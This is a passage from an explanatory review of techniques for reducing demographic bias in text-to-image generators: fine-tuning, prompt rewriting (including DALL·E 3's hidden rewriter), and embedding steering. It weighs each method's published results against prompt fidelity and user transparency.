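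During generation, the model uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of the denoising schedule and the adjusted one for the rest. The broad layout of a picture forms early, while details such as hair and facial features come later. Using the adjusted encoder from the start sometimes added irrelevant objects.

Han and colleagues compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six occupations and 100 pictures per prompt, and repeated the test five times. They defined the gaps as Shen and colleagues did, but with three racial groups.

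| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | CLIP score, gender version | CLIP score, race version | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.54 | 29.3 | 29.3 | – |
| Fair Mapping | 0.46 | 0.34 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 3.6 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.20 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 14.4 |
| LightFair | 0.30 | 0.18 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 2.4 |

LightFair did best, but the test may have favoured it. One of the six occupations, "doctor", was also one of its training prompts. Shen and colleagues trained on a much wider range and tested on unseen jobs. LightFair's training also directly uses CLIP distances, so a higher CLIP score doesn't necessarily mean a person would find the pictures closer to the prompt.

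Han and colleagues' results for Fair Mapping conflict with those in the original paper, where the CLIP score clearly fell. They had to rebuild the method from its description because there was no official code, and they used different prompts. It is therefore still unclear how much Fair Mapping reduces prompt fidelity.

LightFair's images also scored better on measures of picture quality. One of these, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), fell from 275 to 234 for the gender version. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower score means they are more alike. The comparison set was FairFace, a collection of real faces chosen for demographic balance, so a more even mix of people could lower the score even if no single picture looked better.

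LightFair's effect was smaller outside its main test. On 30 captions from the web, it reduced the gender gap only from 0.61 to 0.48. *LightFair* also reports a preliminary test on a model with a transformer in place of the U-Net, where the gap fell from 0.33 to 0.29. Many newer image models use transformers, so the large gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not carry over to them. The method also needs a separate text encoder, so it can't be used on models that lack one.

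### Using these methods in a product

After training, these methods add almost no time to generating a picture. Li and colleagues needed 434 seconds to make 100 pictures with Fair Mapping and 424 without it. The user's prompt also reaches the model unchanged, which avoids the errors that a prompt rewriter can introduce.

The main drawback of training is that it fixes the target in advance. A company that wanted different demographic mixes for doctors in Seoul and Oslo would need a separate version of the model for each, or another way to switch between them. Small add-ons make this easier because a developer can store several and load the one needed. Han and colleagues loaded their gender and race add-ons together, and the average gap across the six combined groups fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

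Covering more subjects takes more training. When Shen and colleagues added sports and personal descriptions to the occupations, bias fell in every category, but the model seemed more likely to produce people with a blend of male and female features. All of these methods also need access to the model itself.

### Do explicit and historical prompts still work?

Fine-tuning can affect prompts outside the training data. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on plain prompts about occupations, the prompt "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." produced a much more even mix of men and women. This is welcome for an unnamed philosopher, but the same effect could put the wrong people in a picture of the founding fathers.

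Adjusting a model could also make it worse at following requests for the group that used to be the default. According to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), many methods overcorrect in this way, and a model adjusted to draw more female doctors often struggles to draw a male one on request. The paper proposes a test with 34 occupations, each paired with the gender that the original model favoured. A developer needs to run this test as well as one with counter-stereotype requests.

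The direct checks on fine-tuned models are reassuring but small. *LightFair* reports no gender errors in 20 pictures for each of four explicit prompts, two for men and two for women. A prompt that failed 14% of the time would still produce 20 correct pictures about once in 20 tries. Two of the prompts, for a male and a female doctor, had also been used in training.

Shen and colleagues checked 36 pictures for a prompt asking for a painting of a woman, and the pictures still showed women. More of the women looked Asian than before, but the numbers of Black and Indian women didn't rise in the same way. The lead author also looked at six pictures for each of 19 prompts from real users, and judged that most stayed close to the originals, though some faces looked less natural, some cartoons became noisier, and the rapper Snoop Dogg became harder to recognise.

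Fine-tuning seems to be less harmful for prompts without people. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) tested Shen and colleagues' method on such prompts and reported FID scores between 1.9 and 4.3, compared with 15.8 to 41.7 for another method. The low scores suggest that fine-tuning did little damage to ordinary scenes.

To avoid the problem, Fair Mapping uses a detector that routes explicit prompts around the added network. This should protect "a male doctor", but not necessarily a prompt that implies a demographic only through context. There is little evidence on historical prompts. *FairImagen* (2025) tests historically gendered roles, but with embedding steering and prompting instead of retrained weights.

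A developer can fill these gaps by running the same explicit and historical prompts before and after the change, using larger samples than the published checks did. To be 95% confident that a request fails less than 2% of the time, a developer needs about 150 pictures with no failures.

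## Rewriting the prompt before the image is made

Retraining requires access to the model's weights. A company that can only send prompts to someone else's image generator can still change who appears in the images by having a language model edit each request first. Rewriting prompts takes little compute, and the developer can change the target demographics at any time. The drawback is that the image model receives a request the user didn't write.

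### From a target to ten prompts

The rewriter first checks whether the prompt includes a person and which attributes it doesn't specify. "A portrait of a veterinarian" includes one person and doesn't specify gender, race or age. The rewriter then picks values for those attributes from the target distribution, adds the matching words to the prompt and sends it to the image model.

Suppose the target is 60% women and 40% men, and 50% white, 20% Black, 20% Asian and 10% Hispanic people. (These numbers are illustrative.) For a batch of ten pictures, the rewriter can meet both targets exactly:

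| Picture | Prompt sent to the image model |
|---|---|
| 1 | A portrait of a white woman who is a veterinarian |
| 2 | A portrait of a Black man who is a veterinarian |
| 3 | A portrait of a white man who is a veterinarian |
| 4 | A portrait of an Asian woman who is a veterinarian |
| 5 | A portrait of a white woman who is a veterinarian |
| 6 | A portrait of a Hispanic woman who is a veterinarian |
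| 7 | A portrait of a white man who is a veterinarian |
| 8 | A portrait of an Asian man who is a veterinarian |
| 9 | A portrait of a Black woman who is a veterinarian |
| 10 | A portrait of a white woman who is a veterinarian |

The rewriter has to shuffle the attributes. If it filled both lists in order, the first six pictures would show women and the first five would show white people, so the batch would contain no white men.

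A system can't meet an exact quota when ten different users each ask for one veterinarian, unless it keeps count across users. It can instead draw the attributes at random for each request. Ten random draws would include exactly six women only about 25% of the time, and about one batch in ten would have fewer than four women or more than eight. Over thousands of requests, the shares would be close to the target.

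Random draws also make it hard to keep a character the same across images. A user who asks for six scenes from a story about a veterinarian could get six different veterinarians. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a July 2022 forum post by a user whose characters changed ethnicity from one image to the next. To avoid this, the rewriter needs access to the earlier conversation and has to reuse the attributes it already chose.

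Correct prompts also don't guarantee correct pictures, because image models often fail to follow requests that go against their defaults. The developer therefore has to count which demographic groups appear in the pictures as well as in the prompts.

### What OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 "at the system level". It applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the technique worked. It reported that, after the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

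OpenAI didn't publish the percentage of positive answers before the change, the number of users or the prompts they saw. The starting percentage can't have been above about 8%, because twelve times that is nearly 100%. But a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both possible, and those would be very different results. The question measured only variety, so a picture of racially diverse founding fathers would have counted as a success.

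In DALL·E 3, released in 2023, ChatGPT wrote the prompts that reached the image model. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT added demographic details only if the user's request left them out, which the company calls conditional transformation. One example shows pictures for the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions.

OpenAI tested two ways to improve the rewriting. It tuned the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to ChatGPT, and it had a second language model edit ChatGPT's rewritten prompt before the image model received it.

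| ChatGPT's system prompt | No second edit | Second edit by GPT-4 | Second edit by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| After tuning | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behaviour. OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean the system handled 64% of prompts correctly.

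OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, because a second edit would have made the system slower and more complex. Tuning the system prompt gained 3.2 points, compared with 16.3 for the best combination. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the tasks, so it's unclear whether most of the remaining errors came from open prompts that the system left unchanged or from closed prompts that it changed.

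### When a rewriter adds too much

According to OpenAI, automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the rewriter put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens in a scene about "tiny potato kings." It had failed at its first step, checking whether the prompt included a person.

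Adding one demographic word to a prompt can change other parts of the image as well as the person. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. Adding that word changed the man's appearance and the blurred scenery behind him.

A rewriter that describes only one member of a group may change how the others look, because an attribute requested for one person can appear on another. This is called attribute leakage. One OpenAI prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect.

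In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer posted a prompt about "a happy child named Kate" making pizza with her friends. DALL·E 3's rewritten version made Kate a Caucasian girl "who shall remain anonymous" and made her friends a Hispanic boy, a Black boy, a South Asian girl and a Middle Eastern girl.

None of those details contradicts the original, since the developer hadn't specified anyone's ethnicity. But the rewriter also removed Kate's name and specified exactly four friends, so a parent who wanted an invitation to a real child's party couldn't have used the result.

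People in the same thread posted what they believed were OpenAI's instructions to the rewriter. One version required a descent and a gender for every person, and another called for all descents "with EQUAL probability". The text is unofficial, and a chatbot can misquote or invent its instructions when someone persuades it to reveal them.

According to Popular AI, Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described similar instructions that Leben had obtained in December 2023, and reported that the rule was gone a month later. Their account makes it more credible that the wording was once used, but it isn't evidence about current products.

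If the text is genuine, its six example descents were badly chosen, because they included both "Caucasian" and "White" but no East Asian group. A model that treated them as the full list would have described a third of people as white and nobody as East Asian.

A rewriter can also add stereotypes even when its instructions don't mention demographics. Park and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, expand neutral prompts about jobs into detailed descriptions. It turned "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a beard and glasses, "a home health aide" into a woman in her late 40s, and "a credit analyst" into a woman in her late 20s. A developer who uses a rewriter only to make pictures more attractive should still check how it describes people.

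### FairPro: new instructions for each prompt

Many newer image generators contain a language model that reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt. In some of them, the language model passes its internal representation of the text to the part that draws the picture, without writing a new prompt. Qwen-Image's system prompt, for example, tells the model to describe colours, shapes, textures and spatial relationships, and doesn't mention demographics.

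Park and colleagues found that such instructions can still affect who appears. Removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the embeddings of neutral prompts. When they had the language model turn its representations back into words, it produced gendered terms that weren't in the original prompts. The demographics in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, which is modest evidence because two sets of descriptions that both lean heavily male would often match by chance.

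FairPro has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first identifies stereotypes or cultural assumptions that the user's prompt might trigger, then writes instructions to counter them. The user's words stay the same. The extra step takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5% to the total time for Qwen-Image and 23% for the faster SANA 1.5.

The table compares FairPro with simpler options on neutral prompts about occupations. The bias score averages results for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. It is 0 if every group appears equally often and 1 if every picture made from a prompt shows the same group.

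| Method | Bias: Qwen-Image | Bias: SANA 1.5 | CLIP similarity: Qwen-Image | CLIP similarity: SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.272 | 0.269 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.277 | 0.262 |

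FairPro reduced bias the most, though both models' images were still much closer to showing a single group than to showing groups in equal shares. Qwen-Image's CLIP similarity didn't change, but SANA's fell by about 5%, the largest drop in the table. GenEval scores fell by less than half a percentage point for both models, but that benchmark would miss many errors in how people look.

Age bias was the hardest to reduce. Across prompts of all lengths, FairPro lowered Qwen-Image's gender bias score from 0.925 to 0.816, but its age bias score only from 0.978 to 0.958. With age groups that covered only adults, Qwen-Image's bias score was 0.728 without FairPro and 0.727 with it.

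The poor result for rewriting the user's prompt applies to rewriting that leaves the person's demographics unspecified. In Park and colleagues' example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which adds variety to the setting but leaves the person as vague as before. Rewriting the prompt as "a Black woman who is a doctor" would give the image model a specific person to draw.

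FairPro has no numerical target, so a developer can't use it to request 12% male nurses. It also requires control of the system prompt, which the customers of a closed model may not have.

### KG-FairDiff: looking up stereotypes

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) gives the rewriter a knowledge graph as a reference. The graph stores facts as three-part statements, such as "nurse – stereotyped as – woman". It contains about 1,200 of these statements, covering stereotypes, their opposites, and clothing and customs from non-Western cultures.

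For each prompt, the system finds the five most relevant statements and gives them to GPT-4o, which writes a new prompt. GPT-4o then scores that prompt from 0 to 1 for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness. The system accepts a rewrite that scores at least 0.75 and has a text similarity of at least 0.80 with the user's original. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

One weakness of the checks is that GPT-4o scores its own rewrites. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't measured whether those scores predict who appears in the pictures. If all five attempts fail, the published procedure uses the last one, even if it has drifted too far from what the user asked for. Using the original prompt instead would be safer.

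The researchers tested the method on 100 prompts about 50 occupations, with ten pictures per prompt. The table shows how far the racial mix was from equal shares, where 0 is equal. The per-prompt score measures this gap for each prompt and then averages the results, while the pooled score measures it once across all the pictures.

| Generator | Per prompt, before | Per prompt, after | Pooled, before | Pooled, after |
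|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Qwen (2512 version) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Z-Image | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The per-prompt gap shrank for five of the seven generators, but the pooled gap grew for four, including all three commercial ones. Both gaps grew for GPT Image 1. The paper also lists an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, but all its figures are identical to GPT Image 1's, which looks like a copying mistake.

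Gender results were mixed too. The pooled gender gap fell from 0.17 to 0.06 for Qwen but rose from 0.04 to 0.18 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers suggest that some generators have built-in diversity measures that conflict with the added descriptions. They also think the retrieved statements may conflict with each other, for example by adding both East Asian and Middle Eastern details to the same person. They didn't test either explanation.

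*KG-FairDiff* reports almost no change in how well pictures matched their prompts, but this result is hard to interpret because it compares the new pictures with the rewritten prompts, so unwanted additions don't count as errors. The rewritten prompts for engineers and scientists included cultural garments and lab coats with decorative motifs. The one for nurses included wristbands and passport photos, and a user who asked for a picture of nurses probably didn't want the passport photos.

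The study also didn't test GPT-4o as a rewriter without the knowledge graph, so it's unclear how much the graph contributes.

### Target-based prompting: exact shares

Nizam and Davis's method, which lets users choose the target mix, is closest to the veterinarian example. If group *i* should make up a share *qᵢ* of *N* pictures, the system makes a separate prompt for that group and generates about *qᵢN* pictures from it. With 50 pictures and equal shares for three groups, two groups would get 17 each and the third would get 16.

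The researchers tested this on 30 occupations and six other prompts, such as "a friendly person". They sorted the people in the pictures into light, medium and dark skin tones and measured the error as:

$$\text{Error} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of pictures that show group *i*, and *K* is the number of groups. With a target of equal shares, the average error for the occupations fell on all four image models:

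| Image model | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

Rewriting the prompt raised the share of pictures showing the two darkest of six skin types from under 2% to 30% for high-status jobs such as doctor and judge. These figures are for Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion made for photorealistic pictures.

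Other ways of adding demographic words did much worse. EntiGen, an earlier method that uses fixed wording, raised the average error on Realistic Vision to 0.378, nearly three times the error with no correction. It gave 78% of the people in high-status jobs dark skin, when the target was 33%.

Nizam and Davis think this happened because captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so the word "dark" changes the picture a lot and "light" hardly changes it. Developers should therefore test each inserted phrase separately.

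The system also produced uneven mixes on request. When the target was 80% Black people for high-status jobs, 43 of 50 pictures showed the darkest skin type. The target uses racial categories but the measurement uses skin tone, which varies within a race, so the two can't match exactly.

There is little evidence on prompt fidelity. Nizam and Davis didn't test whether the added words also changed the setting, clothing or facial expression, leaving that for future work. OpenAI's example of the Japanese man in the park shows why such changes matter. Target-based prompting comes closer to its target than FairPro or KG-FairDiff, but nobody has yet shown that the rest of the picture stays the same.

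### Hidden and visible rewriting

Image generators still rewrite prompts, and companies differ in how much control they give customers over this. The table draws on four pages of developer documentation: OpenAI's *Image generation*, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, and *Prompt Enhancement* from Venice, a smaller AI provider.

| Product | Is rewriting on by default? | Can the developer turn it off? | Can the developer see the new prompt? |
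|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image generation tool | Yes | The listed options include no switch | Yes |
| Google's Imagen 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |
| DALL·E 3 on Microsoft Azure (retired in March 2026) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Venice | No | It stays off unless requested | Yes |

Only Microsoft gives more diverse images as one of the aims of rewriting. The other three describe it as a way to get better or more detailed pictures. In OpenAI's example, the rewriter takes a prompt about a cat hugging an otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". The documentation doesn't say whether the rewriter also adds demographic details for people.

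The last column describes what developers can see. Users of an app built on one of these services see the rewritten prompt only if its developer displays it.

The main objection to hidden rewriting is that users haven't agreed to it. A teacher might publish a picture without knowing that the software added a person's ethnicity to the prompt. Users who dislike a result also can't tell which words to correct. The developer who posted the pizza example wanted OpenAI to publish what its rewriter did, so that customers could decide whether to use it or another model.

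Others in the thread defended the rewriting. One argued that customers can already judge the pictures and go elsewhere. Another thought editing prompts was the least bad option until the training data improved, even if it sometimes produced oddities such as a South Asian dark elf. This is a fair argument for adding variety, but it doesn't explain why the additions should be secret.

Showing users the edited prompt has drawbacks too. Rewritten prompts can run to a long paragraph that few people will read, and some users may delete every demographic detail that isn't white or male. But those users could already type "a white man", and hiding the edit mainly disadvantages people who don't know it happened.

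The option to turn off automatic rewriting is most useful to people who know exactly what image they want. Popular AI describes a study, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target image. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task. The figure covers all kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of demographic edits.

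An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, *What is prompt transformation?*, gave users a sentence to add to their prompts as a workaround for the rewriting. It included the words "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". The later version dropped this advice and stated that customers couldn't disable or customise the rewriting.

Google's switch turns off the whole rewriter, so a customer who objects only to demographic additions also loses the extra detail about lighting and composition. Turning it off brings back the image model's default, which may be just as far from what the user had in mind. A separate setting for demographic additions would avoid the first problem.

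It also makes sense for the system to ask the user when the answer would change the picture and the conversation doesn't settle it. For example, "a medieval king" could be for a history lesson or a fantasy game. Asking about every ordinary open prompt would quickly become annoying, so for those a product could instead generate a varied set of pictures and show the prompt under each one, with the added words marked. If a prompt became "a portrait of a Black man who is a veterinarian", the user could keep "Black man" for the next scene, change it or remove it.

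## Steering the model during generation, and comparing the methods

In embedding steering, a developer who runs the image model leaves the user's prompt unchanged but shifts its embedding, the numbers the model computes from the prompt, in a chosen direction before image generation starts. This needs no retraining, and the developer can adjust the strength of the shift for each image. But the embedding represents the whole prompt, so a shift intended to change a person's gender can also change what that person is doing.

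### Steering a mover

Dai and colleagues tested steering on Qwen-Image with the neutral prompts from IMPLICIT-Bench. Their method needs two short texts, one describing the stereotype and one describing its opposite. The difference between their embeddings gives the direction (Enc is the text encoder):

$$e_{\text{steered}} = e_{\text{neutral}} + \alpha\,\big[\text{Enc}(\text{counter-stereotype text}) - \text{Enc}(\text{stereotype text})\big]$$

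α sets the strength, and at α = 0 nothing changes. For "A mover helping with relocation", the two texts can be "A woman mover helping with relocation" and "A man mover helping with relocation". They share almost all their words, so the subtraction cancels most of the content and leaves roughly the difference between a man and a woman.

A made-up embedding with two numbers shows what α does, though real embeddings contain thousands and no single number stands for gender. The first number is negative for men and positive for women, and the second measures how strongly the text suggests moving furniture. Suppose the neutral prompt is (−2, 5), the man's text is (−3, 5) and the woman's text is (1, 4.5). The woman's second number is lower because the encoder's training data included few women movers. The direction from the man's text to the woman's is then (4, −0.5).

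With α = 1, the steered prompt is (2, 4.5), which should give a woman with boxes. With α = 6, it is (22, 2), and the model may draw a woman with no boxes. A larger α strengthens the side effects along with the intended change.

Dai and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The table gives the average stereotype score that Qwen3-VL assigned, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the share of pictures in which it detected the subject, action and setting of the neutral prompt.

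| Texts used for the direction | Stereotype score, α = 1 | Stereotype score, α = 2 | On prompt, α = 1 | On prompt, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.39 | 3.39 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Only the attributes ("woman", "man") | 3.01 | 2.18 | 85.1% | 71.0% |
| The two explicit prompts | 2.59 | 1.99 | 77.3% | 67.5% |
| Two scenes written by a language model | 1.66 | 1.01 | 46.3% | 23.2% |

The bottom row has the lowest stereotype scores but is nearly useless, because at α = 2 fewer than a quarter of the pictures still showed what the prompt described. For the mover, the language model wrote one text about a strong man lifting heavy boxes and another about a confident woman in a hard hat directing a team. Subtracting one from the other changes the gender but also replaces lifting with directing. The two texts should differ only in the attribute the developer wants to change.

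These scores don't measure the mix of people across pictures. A picture that contradicts the stereotype scores 0, so a model that drew only women as movers would score very well. Dai and colleagues steered every picture towards the counter-stereotype. A developer who wanted equal shares of women and men would have to steer half the pictures towards each.

### Reusable directions

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, avoided writing two texts for every prompt by calculating directions that a developer can store and reuse. For "female", they took prompts for ten professions, subtracted each prompt's embedding from that of the same prompt with "female" added, and averaged the differences. They stored 14 directions, covering two genders, four racial groups and their eight combinations. For each picture, the system picks a direction according to the target mix and adds it to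 the prompt's embedding.

The steering strength (α) needed to change the gender shown depends on the occupation. On FLUX.1-dev, images of carpenters switched from men to women at an α of about 0.75, while images of nurses switched from women to men only at about 1.5. Above 3, the images stopped looking like carpenters or nurses.

Sambandham and Schön then fixed α at 1.25 and generated 100 portraits for each of four jobs they hadn't used to calculate the directions. Higher entropy means a more even mix. The last column is the average probability that three vision-language models gave to "yes" when asked whether the person had that job.

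| Job | Gender entropy, before and after | Race entropy, before and after | Job recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

Variety increased greatly, and the jobs remained almost as recognisable. Nurses ended with the least even gender mix, with an entropy of 0.68, which corresponds to a split of about 82–18. Directions for gender alone raised the entropy to 0.95, so correcting race at the same time weakened the gender correction. Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were similar, although the recognition score for mechanics fell further, from 0.69 to 0.61.

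FLUX has two text encoders, which may help explain the small loss. The method changes only the single CLIP embedding that summarises the whole prompt. The other encoder, T5, still passes on the user's original wording in detail.

The same design is a weakness when a picture contains several people. Sambandham and Schön warn that a steered prompt for "a team of doctors" could produce a team whose members all belong to one group, and that the method can't reliably give two people in the same picture different genders.

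### Removing the demographic signal

*FairImagen*, published in October 2025, removes demographic information from the embedding before adding any. It starts with a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", and averages the embeddings for each group. The differences between these averages show which directions separate the groups. A technique called FairPCA then finds a set of directions that keeps as much of the other information as possible while avoiding those. With the directions to keep as the columns of a matrix *P*, the method changes an embedding *e* as follows:

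$$e' = PP^{\top}e \qquad\qquad e'' = e' + \epsilon\,\delta\,\nu_g$$

The left-hand formula discards everything outside the kept directions. This alone can make people look androgynous, so the right-hand formula adds a group's direction, *ν*, back to the embedding that summarises the prompt. The amount added, *δ*, is drawn at random from the example prompts for that group, and *ε* sets the overall strength.

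The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations and 12 pictures of each. The table gives the share of the less common gender, which is half of their gender score.

| Method | Less common gender | CLIPScore | Picture quality (MUSIQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Adding a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 15% | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 28% | 0.771 | 0.541 |
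| Naming a gender in each prompt | 37% | 0.766 | 0.586 |

FairImagen did better than the other embedding methods in the comparison, but naming the gender in the prompt did better still, with almost the same CLIPScore and higher image quality. The researchers treat naming the gender as an upper bound because a person has to write each prompt. Treating it that way seems too generous to FairImagen, since a language model can add the words automatically.

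Correcting gender and race together was harder. Pictures of a CEO became more varied, but their backgrounds and styles also became less consistent.

The strongest argument for FairImagen is how it handled historical roles, in prompts including "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairImagen still generated mostly men, while naming genders in the prompts inevitably put some women in these roles. The researchers conclude that FairImagen leaves a gender association in place when the prompt strongly implies one.

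Keeping the Pope male is right, but keeping the blacksmith male is more doubtful, because the prompt names no particular person and leaves room for some variety. FairImagen has no information about history and applies the same calculation to every prompt, so the men probably remain because the association with men is too strong or too spread out to remove. A stereotype could survive for the same reason. The test covered only gender, so it doesn't show whether the method would put people of the wrong race into a historical scene.

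### Bias from a combination of words

Most of these tests use only a job title, but ordinary prompts contain more detail. *How Bias Binds*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Chang and Chen, studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Stable Diffusion 1.5 already tends to draw assistants as women, and the word "pink" strengthens that tendency. Other details have the opposite effect. For example, pictures of secretaries were less skewed towards women when the prompt had them carrying a briefcase.

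A method that reduces gender skew when the prompt names only a job can fail when the prompt adds an accessory. On a scale where 0 is an even split, an earlier method, DGDebias, cut the skew for a plain "CEO" from 0.91 to 0.04, but the skew was 0.61 when the CEO also wore or carried something. Another method, FairQueue, kept the genders nearly even across these longer prompts, but its images followed the prompt less closely. Its average VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 0.45, compared with 0.63 for the unmodified model, and many of its images no longer showed recognisable signs of the job.

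Li and colleagues propose a method that removes the gendered part from selected words in the prompt. At each step, it then checks which gender the unfinished picture is tending towards and adds back some of the part associated with the other gender. On the longer prompts, this reduced the average skew to 0.04 with a VQAScore of 0.62, almost the same as the unmodified model's.

Removing too much can delete the person from the picture. When the researchers removed the "woman" direction from both "an assistant" and "a pink hat", the picture showed a hat but no person. The "woman" direction also represents being human. Sambandham and Schön's results fit this explanation, because their "male" and "female" directions were positively correlated rather than opposite. A direction made by subtracting text about a man from text about a woman cancels what the two have in common, so steering with it should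 be less likely to remove the person.

### Choosing an attribute for each picture

FairT2I, by Sakurai and Sato, starts from the mixture formula in which *p(z | y)* is the share of pictures with each value of an unstated attribute. The method replaces the model's own shares with ones the developer chooses. A language model first lists the attributes a prompt leaves open. The system then samples a value for each and generates a picture with those values.

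The shares come from this formula:

$$p(z \mid y) = \frac{\exp\big(s(y,z)/T\big)}{\sum_{z'} \exp\big(s(y,z')/T\big)}$$

Here *s* scores how well a value fits the prompt, and *T*, the temperature, evens out the scores. If *s* is the logarithm of each group's share of the workforce, a temperature of 1 reproduces those shares. In a country where 88% of nurses are women, the system requests 88% women at *T* = 1, about 73% at *T* = 2, and 50% at very high temperatures. A developer can therefore set *T* to get any mix between the national statistics and equal shares. Sakurai and Sato's experiments used only equal shares.

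The derivation combines the model's denoising directions for every possible value, weighted by these shares. Computing them all would be slow, so the system picks one value at random and adds it to the end of the prompt, as in "gender: non-binary". This makes FairT2I a kind of prompt rewriting in practice, so a customer who can only send prompts could use it.

Twenty people rated sets of nine pictures from 1 to 5 for 50 occupations and 50 general prompts. With GPT-4o listing the attributes, the average diversity rating for occupations rose from 2.79 to 3.92, while the prompt-following rating fell from 4.08 to 3.79. For the general prompts, diversity rose from 2.76 to 3.44 and prompt-following fell from 4.16 to 4.02. Picture quality hardly changed.

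The result depends on the list the language model writes. DeepSeek-V3, the other language model tested, gave only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations, and the system can't use a value that isn't on the list. With DeepSeek-V3's lists, the pictures of nurses included very few men. GPT-4o listed too much for the prompt "inspiration". It included genders, races, ages and professions, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration.

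### Comparing two goals at once

When one method reduces bias more and another follows the prompt better, neither is best overall. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier, and these are the ones still worth considering.

Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, applied this to Fair Diffusion and DeCoDi, two methods that correct the picture during denoising. They generated 100 pictures from the prompt "The face of a nurse" at each of 50 settings per method, varying the guidance scale and the correction strength. The table compares some of the frontier settings with the unmodified models.

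| Setting | CLIP similarity | Gender entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.09 |
| Fair Diffusion, weaker correction | 0.235 | 0.70 |
| Fair Diffusion, stronger correction | 0.234 | 0.95 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, default | 0.236 | 0.06 |
| DeCoDi, highest CLIP similarity | 0.240 | 0.37 |
| DeCoDi, most even mix | 0.225 | 1.00 |

Both Fair Diffusion settings beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on both measures, so these numbers give no reason to prefer the original model. Three of DeCoDi's six settings, including the one with the most even mix, have a lower CLIP similarity than Stable Diffusion XL, so the researchers' figures don't support their claim that DeCoDi's whole frontier dominates that model.

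The comparison also favours the mitigations because the researchers tried 50 settings for each of them but only the default for the two unmodified models. Fair Diffusion's best settings used a guidance scale of 12, well above Stable Diffusion 1.5's usual 7.5, and stronger guidance by itself brings pictures closer to the prompt. Without a mitigation, changing such settings did little to reduce bias. On FLUX, no combination of guidance scale and number of steps raised the gender entropy above about 0.25.

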